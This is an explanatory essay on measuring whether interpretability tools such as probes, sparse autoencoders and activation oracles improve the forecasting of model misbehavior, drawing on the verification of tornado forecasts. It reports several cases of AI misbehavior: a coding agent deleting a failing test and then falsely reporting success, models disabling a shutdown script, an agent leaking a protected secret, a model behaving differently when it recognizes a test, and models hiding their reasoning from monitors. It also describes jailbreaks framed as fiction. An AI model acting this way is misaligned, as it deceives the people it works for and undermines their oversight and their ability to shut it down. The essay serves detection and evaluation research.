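# Measuring whether interpretability improves the prediction of model misbehavior

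## Why judge interpretability by what it predicts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between, called activations, aren't written by hand and can't be read at a glance, so researchers build tools to interpret them. One hope is that these tools will help people predict misbehavior that the model's visible text doesn't reveal. Whether they do is an empirical question, and meteorologists have been developing methods for evaluating forecasts since 1884.

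A white-box method uses a model's activations, weights or gradients (the signals that adjust the weights in training). A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. For example, having a person or a second language model read a transcript and judge whether the model is lying is a black-box method. Black-box methods take little effort to run and are often good, so they are the natural baseline for white-box methods.

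### The tools and the misbehaviors

The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier. A researcher collects activations from cases with known labels, such as honest answers and lies, and fits a weight for each number in the activation. The probe's output is σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a probability, but it isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

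A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Researchers turned to this method because single neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

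An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, for four models that included Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. An investigator inserts the activations into reserved slots in the oracle's prompt and asks a question, such as whether the speaker is hiding something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information an activation holds from the oracle's ability to put it into words. An oracle may fail to report information that the activation holds, so a "no" is weaker evidence than it seems.

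A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description presumably contains much of the information in the activation.

Three misbehaviors recur in the forecasting experiments of 2025 and 2026. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model do what its training taught it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may comply when the user presents the request as dialogue for a thriller. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. A sycophantic model may get a sum right, then apologize and change its answer when the user says that, as a mathematics teacher, they are sure it is wrong. Deception is acting to give someone a false belief, as when a coding agent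 deletes a test it could not pass and then reports that every test passed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists recent attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

### Finley's tornadoes

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what happened. National weather services began issuing forecasts between 1850 and 1870. For the first decades, few people gave much thought to how to grade them, but a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps changed that.

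In March 1884 John Finley began forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. In July he published the results. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them for the three months:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
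| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 98.2% of the time. That forecaster would have made 51 errors, compared with Finley's 95.

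Finley's forecasts had some value. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his no-tornado forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. He did predict too many tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from Australian weather researchers, reports that he forecast them roughly twice as often as they occurred. The percentage of correct forecasts is a bad measure for a rare event because thousands of easy no-tornado forecasts make up most of the score.

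Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance. If 100 tornado forecasts are scattered at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of them with tornadoes, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 ≈ 1.8 will be hits. Finley had 28, a surplus of 26.2. Gilbert took the number of occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both (123), subtracted the same 1.8, and divided the surplus by the result. This gave 0.216, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (54.9%), subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions for which he had forecast one (2.6%), and got 0.523. Within a few months, the same forecasts had been scored at 0.966, 0.216 and 0.523, so anyone quoting one of these numbers had to explain what it measured.

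Gilbert credited the surplus to "skill in inference", and meteorologists still use the word "skill". The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) verification guide defines it as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. A skill score is the share of the reference's error that the new forecast removes. The reference can be random chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today), or climatology (the event's long-run frequency, usually called the base rate outside meteorology).

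A forecast can be compared with different references, and by 1891 H. H. Clayton was asking for a harder one than chance. Clayton argued that weather forecasts become valuable only when they beat what people could say from knowing the local climate. He also wanted to know how much a forecast added to what an ordinary person gathers from "the ordinary portents of the sky". For a language model, the equivalent of those portents is the transcript, which anyone can read. A white-box forecast that beats the base rate but does no better than a careful reader of the transcript gives that reader no new information.

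Finley's forecasts were also handicapped because they were yes-or-no statements, which scored worse than always predicting no tornado. Suppose he had instead given a 28% chance wherever he forecast a tornado and 0.9% everywhere else. His squared error would have been about 14% lower than that of a constant forecast of the 1.8% base rate. This comparison favors him, since he could have known those frequencies only afterwards.

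### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three things people mean by a good forecast. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own best judgment. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

A forecast's quality and its value can easily differ. WMO gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and almost no value. Conversely, a weather model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots may score badly on most measures and still be very useful to the person who writes the public forecast. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic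 value." Nichols, a contemporary of Finley, observed in 1890 that value depends on the stakes, so a probability too low to justify an ordinary prediction might well justify a tornado warning.

All three apply to AI. A language model that estimates a 30% chance of deception but reports 5%, because its instructions discourage alarms, fails on consistency. A probe whose numbers match outcomes has quality. But if it flags only prompts that a simple text filter would have blocked, it has no value to a company already running that filter. Most of the lessons from Finley concern quality, the one of the three that a test on recorded cases can measure.

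### The case for prediction as the test

Anticipating safety problems was one of the field's original aims. In a founding paper, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering language models would help researchers explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps foresee those of future models (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

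Researchers have often judged interpretability tools by something other than what they help predict. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the problems this caused their team at Google DeepMind. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but it was unclear what the remaining error meant or how low it needed to be. The team learned far more by testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They had predicted that a probe built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret it, but it mostly did not. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

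Their general advice is to tie research to a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress toward the goal that matters. Such a task can test understanding. Someone who claims to understand a behavior should derive a falsifiable prediction from the claim and test it.

Counterfactual simulatability turns that advice into a measurement by scoring an explanation on how well it lets a reader predict what the model will do on altered inputs. The model that abandoned its correct sum may give in to any pushback, or it may have given in because the user claimed to be a mathematics teacher. Both explanations fit the original conversation, but they lead to different predictions if the user never makes that claim. An evaluator can test them by deleting the claim and running the model again. Over a few hundred such edits, the evaluator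 scores how accurately a reader with the explanation predicts the model's behavior, and compares that with the score of a reader who has seen only the original transcript.

Judging interpretability by what it predicts rightly rules out vague explanations, which are common. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that when researchers tried released oracles on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

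Experience is another reason to insist on a black-box reference. Nanda and colleagues investigated why models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down, even after an explicit request to allow it. They started with the simplest method, reading Gemini's written reasoning. It suggested that Gemini was confused because it could not both finish its assigned math problems and comply with the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, so they had made a successful counterfactual prediction from text alone.

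Forecasts based on a model's written reasoning may become less accurate. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, activations should improve the forecast more with each generation of models. Measuring the improvement for each generation would test this.

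### Objections

A trained probe can predict a behavior without explaining it. Fabrizio and Guy, in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, propose correlating internal states with misbehavior directly, without waiting for a full understanding. One of their detectors treats a model's activations, laid out by layer and token, much like the pixels of an image. In tests on three language models, it beat ordinary probes at spotting hallucinations (made-up facts), but it doesn't explain why a model makes things up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by prediction favors such methods. It argues that interpretability methods must compete with black-box methods despite having extra overhead, so what survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding".

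This is right about what forecast skill measures. A high score shows that activations hold usable information about a behavior and that the tool extracts it. But people often want explanations because they should keep working where a correlation breaks. Researchers can test for this by training a tool on one kind of lie and using it to forecast another. DeepMind's sparse probes were supposed to have this advantage but mostly lacked it. An explanation that doesn't improve forecasts on altered inputs, new topics or new models might still be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could confirm it.

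Another worry is that understanding is useful in ways no forecasting test will measure. A commenter on the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. Nanda and colleagues accept much of this argument and report disagreement within their own team. They allow that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want some fraction of the field to pursue it, but they claim that too many researchers already prefer it.

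Cammarata's October 2026 essay offers support to both sides. After many months of studying neurons and circuits, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that networks are far more legible than the field believed, and that most neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. No forecasting test would have justified those months of work. But the essay also describes an explanation that went unchecked. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to read back out. Examples like this convinced much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The interpretation implied that later neurons would read the combination, but Cammarata now reports that nothing does.

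*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has since tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Researchers can pursue basic science like this for its own sake and test how well it forecasts when someone proposes to use it for warnings. Forensic work is harder to judge by its forecasts. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real system last month is explaining a past event, and forecast skill measures only part of what makes that explanation good.

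The strongest objection is that there is sometimes no ground truth to check predictions against. Finley could compare his tornado forecasts with what happened, but a lie that fools everyone leaves a transcript that looks honest, and white-box tools may matter most in such cases. The DeepMind post's motivating example has this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* calls the 8% more believable. It probably is, but the experiment provides no true rate to compare it with.

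Researchers usually establish ground truth by training a model to have a known hidden behavior, which makes it a model organism, and then testing whether a tool or a person can find it. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked investigators who did not know the goal to find it. However, planted behaviors may not resemble those that arise on their own. Nanda and colleagues warn that findings from model organisms may be quirks that do not generalize, and that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

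Meteorologists face a milder form of this problem. Finley wrote that his reports, from over 800 stations, were too sparse to cover the districts. The WMO's guide says that forecasters can usually ignore observation errors that are much smaller than the forecast errors. That condition probably holds for jailbreaks, where anyone can read the answer, and for sycophancy on questions with known answers. There is little reason to think it holds for strategic deception in ordinary use. Skill at forecasting planted lies is at best indirect evidence that a tool can forecast hidden ones, though failure on planted lies is a stronger reason not to trust it.

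### The procedure

A forecasting test for an interpretability tool has six parts.

1. Event: define the misbehavior tightly enough that two people labeling the same transcript would agree. Finley counted a hit only if the funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period.
2. Baselines: fix the base-rate forecast and the strongest black-box forecast before looking at any white-box result.
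3. Probabilities: require a number between 0 and 1 for every case, before anyone knows the outcome.
4. Calibration: check that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.
5. Skill: report how much of the strongest black-box forecast's error disappears once the forecaster also has the activations.
6. Uncertainty: put an interval around that gain. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but he had only 51 tornadoes.

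## Defining the misbehavior to be predicted and labeling it

"The model gets jailbroken" is too vague to forecast. Suppose the model answers the request for thriller dialogue with a scene in which a character builds a bomb but never mentions quantities. One reader will call this a jailbreak and another won't. An event definition should settle such cases before anyone sees a forecast. It names the model, the inputs, what counts, who judges, and the lead time, which is how long before the behavior the forecaster has to commit. For example:

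> Qwen3-32B, with no system prompt and a temperature of 0.7, answers a request drawn at random from a fixed list of 2,000 harmful requests framed as fiction. The event occurs if the answer contains at least one correct step toward the harm that is specific enough to follow and was not in the request. A refusal followed by such a step counts. Two people judge each answer without seeing any forecast, and a third decides when they disagree. The forecast is due after the model has processed the request and before it generates its first word.

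(Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is.) Under this definition, the thriller scene counts only if one of its steps would work as written. The list of inputs matters as much as the wording of the definition. The WMO warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and make skill look higher than it is. For example, if the list mixed bomb requests with cake recipes, any forecaster that could tell the two apart would look more skilled than it is.

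Two people can test a definition by labeling the same transcripts separately. The percentage on which they agree is misleading for the same reason that Finley's 96.6% was. If each person marks 20 of 1,000 transcripts as misbehavior and they have only 10 of those in common, they agree on 98% of the transcripts. They would agree on about 96.1% if each had marked 20 at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labelers achieve, which here is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49. Meteorologists use the same formula to grade yes-or-no forecasts and call it the Heidke skill score.

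Some events can be labeled without a judge. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gave an AI agent a secret, such as a password-like token, and a rule never to share it. A second agent then pressed for the secret for up to 20 rounds. A leak is any output that contains the secret string, so a text search gives the same label every time. The labels are still slightly off, because in two episodes the agent wrote the secret back into the protected file it came from, which the rule allows but the search counts as a leak.

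### Lead time and the four tasks

In one of Raghav's episodes, the agent read the token in the first round and refused to share it in the next four. In the sixth, the other agent described the request as a routine handoff, and the agent posted the token. A forecaster could predict whether the agent will ever leak the token, whether it will leak it in this round or the next, or whether its next output will be the leak. In round two, only the "ever" label is positive. On held-out episodes, a probe that read Qwen3-32B's activations just before each output predicted whether that output would be a leak with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; guessing would give 0.5.) A text classifier trained on the same data did almost as well. Raghav found that the probe was only modestly accurate for this round or the next, and weak for "ever".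 Without a lead time, readers can therefore learn little from a score about how much warning a user would get.

Researchers use "prediction" for at least four tasks, which leave the user with different options.

A forecast made before the answer begins can use only the prompt or the activations it produces. At that point, whoever uses the forecast can still refuse the request, send it to a more cautious model or ask a person to watch. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on input activations to warn that a model would refuse or be jailbroken, and found the behavior of longer outputs harder to estimate. *ForeSight* (2026) makes its forecast after one generated token. It also points out that a harmful prompt does not imply a harmful answer, because the model may refuse. Labeling prompts as harmful is therefore different from predicting harmful answers.

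**Forecasting during reasoning.** A forecast made while the model is still reasoning lets the user stop it, steer it or start again. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open models that reason in writing before they answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer from there, and had an automated judge label the answer. When the judge gave a score between 0 and 1, they split the scores into two labels at 0.5. These labels can be used to test forecasts of the answer the model would give if it stopped now, or of the answer it will give when it finishes. A probe on the activations after 20 sentences could predict the safety of an answer up to 50 sentences later. The equivalent for agents is to forecast a bad action from the steps that lead up to it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) includes a university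 admissions case in which publishing criteria and revising the weights of a scoring rubric each look legitimate, but together make it possible to favor chosen candidates. Language models that read the early steps struggled to recognize the danger.

A detector that looks for misbehavior in a finished transcript runs too late to stop the model from producing the text, but its user can still withhold the answer, undo an action, investigate or count incidents. Although this isn't forecasting in the everyday sense, the same scores apply because the detector isn't given the label. The WMO notes that verification methods suit estimates as well as forecasts.

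**Predicting what an edit to the prompt would change.** With this prediction, a user can find which part of the prompt to fix and can test an explanation of the behavior, as in the example of the user who claimed to be a mathematics teacher. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster to read one run of a reasoning model and estimate how much deleting each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of the same answer.

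Good detection can look like good forecasting unless someone checks when the alarm was raised. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that fall into a repetition loop and run until they hit a limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and marked the first token of each loop as its onset. A rule that raises an alarm when a response reaches the limit had a nearly perfect AUROC, although that alarm comes too late to be a warning. Probes trained to fire early raised their first alarm a median of 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on two of the three models. On the third, the median first alarm came after the onset.

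### Outcomes are rates

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and harmful instructions in another. Each prompt therefore has a rate of misbehavior, p, which is the probability that the model misbehaves in any single run. If p is 0.5, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, whatever happens in the next run.

Estimating p requires running the prompt many times. With n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 0.5 and 30 runs, this is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09, so about 95% of estimates fall between 0.32 and 0.68. Halving the standard error takes 120 runs. Turning the estimate into a yes-or-no label at a threshold of 0.5 adds labeling errors, because prompts with true rates of 0.45 and 0.55 will often get the wrong label.

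The effect of an edit is even harder to measure, because the rates for both versions of the prompt have sampling error. If an edit cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.3 and each version is run 30 times, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/30 + 0.21/30) ≈ 0.12. The experimenter will usually fail to distinguish even an effect this large from no effect. Levy and colleagues ran each version 10 times and kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of the runs of the original prompt. This reduces the noise, but it also removes the prompts on which the model's answers were most evenly split, where a small edit might matter most.

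With 3,000 runs, a researcher can try 100 prompts 30 times each or 3,000 prompts once each. Using more prompts is usually better for checking calibration, but repeated runs are necessary when the question is about one prompt or an edit to it.

### Why deception is hardest to label

A chemist can check whether an answer contains working bomb-making steps, but whether a model lied also depends on what it believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several ways to mislabel a response as a lie. A model fine-tuned to give false answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model may also be role-playing. In one test, the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent and that nobody else knew about a security breach. Gemini assured the president that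 all was well, and narrated its own posture as it did so. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After being told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, so persistently that Smith and colleagues think it may have been sincere.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid some of these problems by leaving out intent. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts labeled for knowing falsehoods. A transcript contains one if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. Misleading but true statements don't count, unless the model wrongly thinks they are false. Any of three grounds is enough to say that a model believes something:

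- **Evidence in the context.** The transcript clearly establishes the fact. In one example, an assistant's instructions and a database lookup both show a fraud hold on a customer's account, and the assistant tells the customer that the account is in good standing.
- **Answers when pressure is removed.** The model states the fact with high probability once researchers remove whatever gave it a reason to say otherwise, changing as little else as possible. In one test they kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in 10 out of 10 neutral runs, then added a hint pointing to another answer.
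- **Training that instilled the belief.** The model does well on training data that it could fit only by absorbing the fact, as when researchers train a model organism to have a hidden goal.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript contains enough evidence to label it, and introspective otherwise. For example, two model organisms may deny the same hidden goal in identical words when only one of them has it, so nobody can label their denials from the visible text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, whose labels carry over from one model to another, and tested them on both kinds.

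The labels for introspective falsehoods are weaker. Removing pressure reveals the relevant belief only if the belief survives the change of prompt, and Gemini's apparent switch to believing it was Qwen suggests that it may not. Ten matching answers out of ten are also compatible with a true matching rate as low as 0.74 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). As for training, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

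Cooney and colleagues tested whether models act on hidden beliefs in unrelated tasks. They trained one model to believe that its user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine form "allée". This is better evidence of a belief than a confession, which a model could learn by rote. The researchers also required the model to state the belief in its written reasoning. They acknowledge that showing a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that someone can detect somehow. Labels taken from written reasoning also favor detectors that read it, and, as Smith and colleagues point out, deception is labeled honest whenever the model doesn't state it in that reasoning. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that labeling deception may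 therefore require access to the model's internal state, though it concedes that extensive behavioral tests may be enough.

### Small label errors and rare events

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. They compared a sample of the labels with verdicts from a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, that followed a long rubric. Half the transcripts in FIBS contain falsehoods, so errors at this rate do little harm. Now suppose a judge with the same error rate labels 100,000 transcripts from ordinary use, of which 1% contain misbehavior:

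| | Labeled misbehavior | Labeled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehavior | 993 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 733 | 98,267 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,726 | 98,274 | 100,000 |

About 42% of the transcripts labeled as misbehavior are honest. A perfect detector would not flag these, so it would appear to catch only 58% of the misbehavior. If the true rate of misbehavior were 0.1%, honest transcripts would make up 88% of those labeled as misbehavior.

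A researcher who knows the judge's error rate e can correct the overall rate of misbehavior. If q is the share of transcripts labeled as misbehavior, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which recovers the 1% here. This formula assumes that the judge errs equally often on honest and dishonest transcripts. The corrected rate would range from 0.75% to 1.17% across the interval for e, and the correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

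Label errors unrelated to the forecasts make every forecaster look less accurate. But errors that depend on a transcript's wording can distort the comparison between white-box and black-box methods, because a forecaster that reads the same wording is scored as correct when it repeats the judge's mistakes. Some errors are far more common than 0.74%. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to check one published lying dataset, the model's judgments differed from 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. Part of the problem was the dataset's multiple-choice questions, roughly a third of which may have faulty answer keys.

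### Auditing the labels

A random audit would be inefficient in the example above, because only about five of 300 randomly drawn transcripts would be labeled as misbehavior. An auditor who drew all 300 from the transcripts with that label would expect to find about 127 labeling mistakes.

Control runs measure false labels directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave some agents a hidden side task and others only honest work, then had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge each step. When the model judged honest work on one set of tasks, it wrongly reported side-task activity in at most 0.13% of its judgments. But episodes have many steps, so between 7% and 24% of the honest episodes, depending on the agent, contained at least one false label. An auditor should measure label errors in the same unit as the event being predicted, whether that is a step or an episode.

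Nearly all of those false labels involved one side task, disabling a firewall. The judge's instructions counted deleting any blocking rule as weakening the firewall, even when the deletion was harmless. Two further checks, one by the same model with more information and one by a different model, reproduced at least 95% of the sampled labels. High agreement shows that judges apply a definition consistently, but the definition can still be wrong.

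Labeling the same steps again, first with the same information and then with more, helps to separate noise from missing context. On a sample from another set of tasks, Haiku kept at least 95% of its labels when asked the identical question, 90% when it also saw the agent's reasoning, and 83% when it saw the full transcript. A stronger model then relabeled 40 disputed steps, and its label matched the original on 9 and the one based on the agent's reasoning on 22.

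The time at which a misbehavior starts needs to be checked separately from whether it occurred. De Negri and colleagues checked their judge's work by hand and confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops it had found, but kept its onset for only 74% to 92% of those. If the judge marks the onset too late, an alarm that went off after the loop began can count as an early warning.

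## Choosing black-box baselines

Suppose a probe forecasts which fiction-framed requests Qwen3-32B will answer, and its squared error is 30% lower than a reference forecast's. That result is weak if the reference gave every request the same probability, but remarkable if the reference came from a strong language model trained on thousands of Qwen's past answers. The candidate baselines, very roughly from weakest to strongest, are base rates, crude features of the text, a language model that reads the transcript, the model's own report, a forecaster trained on the model's past behavior, and further runs of the model. The order depends on the event being predicted, so a researcher should compare the baselines on development data and choose the best one before looking at the test cases.

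### Base rates and word counts

Beating the overall base rate shows only that a forecaster can tell some cases from others, yet many forecasters barely beat it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 classifiers for each of 41 language models to predict, from the text of an exam question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. Most of the 492 classifiers did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing or a constant forecast of the model's average accuracy, and the best had an AUROC of only about 0.7.

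The base rate of each dataset or family of prompts is harder to beat than a single constant forecast. Suppose half the test requests use a fictional frame and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half are blunt and succeed 2% of the time. Forecasting 40% for every fictional request and 2% for every blunt one removes 22% of the squared error of a constant 21% forecast. This baseline has an AUROC of 0.79, although it gives every fictional request the same forecast. A probe has to beat it before anyone can conclude that the probe detects more than the frame.

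The next simplest baselines use the length and word counts of the input. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a math or programming problem correctly, using activations from just before it began its answer. They compared the probes with two text baselines, the length of the question and a linear model of its word counts, weighted toward distinctive words. On math problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always choosing its most likely next token, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for length.

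The probe's margin over the baseline was often smaller. For one of two small coding models, word counts scored 0.86 and the probe about 0.9. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length scored 0.73, above the linear probe's 0.68 but below the 0.75 of a more flexible probe. Without the length baseline, readers might have taken the 0.68 as evidence that the activations held information beyond simple features of the question.

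Lugoloobi and colleagues also checked whether the probes were only detecting what people find hard. On one set of contest problems, the probes predicted a model's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did, so they were picking up something more. The probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and the AUROC for word counts fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information the linear probe missed was still there in a form it couldn't use.

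These probes predict success at a task, and misbehavior may not be equally predictable. The researchers also did not compare the probes with a language model that reads the question, so the results do not show how much of the signal such a model could get from the text.

### Readers of the transcript

A forecaster that beats a capable reader has found something the reader missed, which is the main reason to want a white-box tool. But any reader is easy to beat if its prompt is careless. Levy and colleagues tried three prompts for each of their readers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a small pilot sample and kept the best one, which is a sensible minimum. People are a poor substitute for a strong model as the reader. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people predicted which tasks GPT-4 would get right only marginally better than chance.

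The reader should make two forecasts, one with the model's visible reasoning and one without. A probe that beats only the forecast made without the reasoning can stand in for the reasoning when it is unavailable. How useful that is may depend on how much of the reasoning a user can see. According to OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the user interface on long simulated cyber tasks.

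Recent tests add to the evidence that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker baseline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one of the report's tests, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote out no steps and still solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts the trend will continue as models scale.

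A researcher can also ask the model itself, either before it acts ("would you answer this request?") or afterwards ("why did you answer it?"). If a white-box forecast beats the model's own report, the tool has revealed something that the model can't or won't describe. A model isn't necessarily the best forecaster of its own behavior, even when it can read its own reasoning. Levy and colleagues tested this with the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, which did substantially worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The larger models' greater ability outweighed any advantage OLMo had from familiarity with its own transcripts.

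### Forecasters trained on past behavior

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read OLMo's reasoning as ordinary English. They had no chance to learn patterns specific to OLMo, such as a phrase that tends to precede an answer that will change on the next run. Levy and colleagues trained two "Behavior Forecasters" to learn such patterns. One is the forecaster of prompt deletions described earlier. The other also reads a single run, but estimates how often the model would give the same answer if rerun. Rerunning the model supplied the training labels, so no human labeling was needed.

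They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the results were:

| Forecast by | Effect of deleting part of the prompt | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Behavior Forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

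The text of a run thus contains far more information about the next run than a strong model finds by reading it. If a probe beats Claude Opus 4.6 by a similar margin, the extra information it uses may also be in the text. To show that activations add information, the probe has to beat a forecaster trained on the same kind of text.

Behavior Forecasters aren't strictly black-box, because each starts as a copy of the model it will forecast. When the researchers started from random weights instead, the correlation for OLMo fell from 0.723 to 0.534 on deletions and from 0.568 to 0.477 on repeated answers. This drop probably overstates the value of OLMo's own weights, since a network with random weights also starts without any knowledge of language. Starting from a different pretrained model would separate the two effects and provide a proper black-box baseline.

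In the same experiments, removing the written reasoning lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.568 to 0.316 but barely changed the correlation for deletions, which went from 0.723 to 0.714. Levy and colleagues describe the loss as substantial on both tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the small drop for deletions. How much the reasoning helps a reader seems to depend on the event being predicted.

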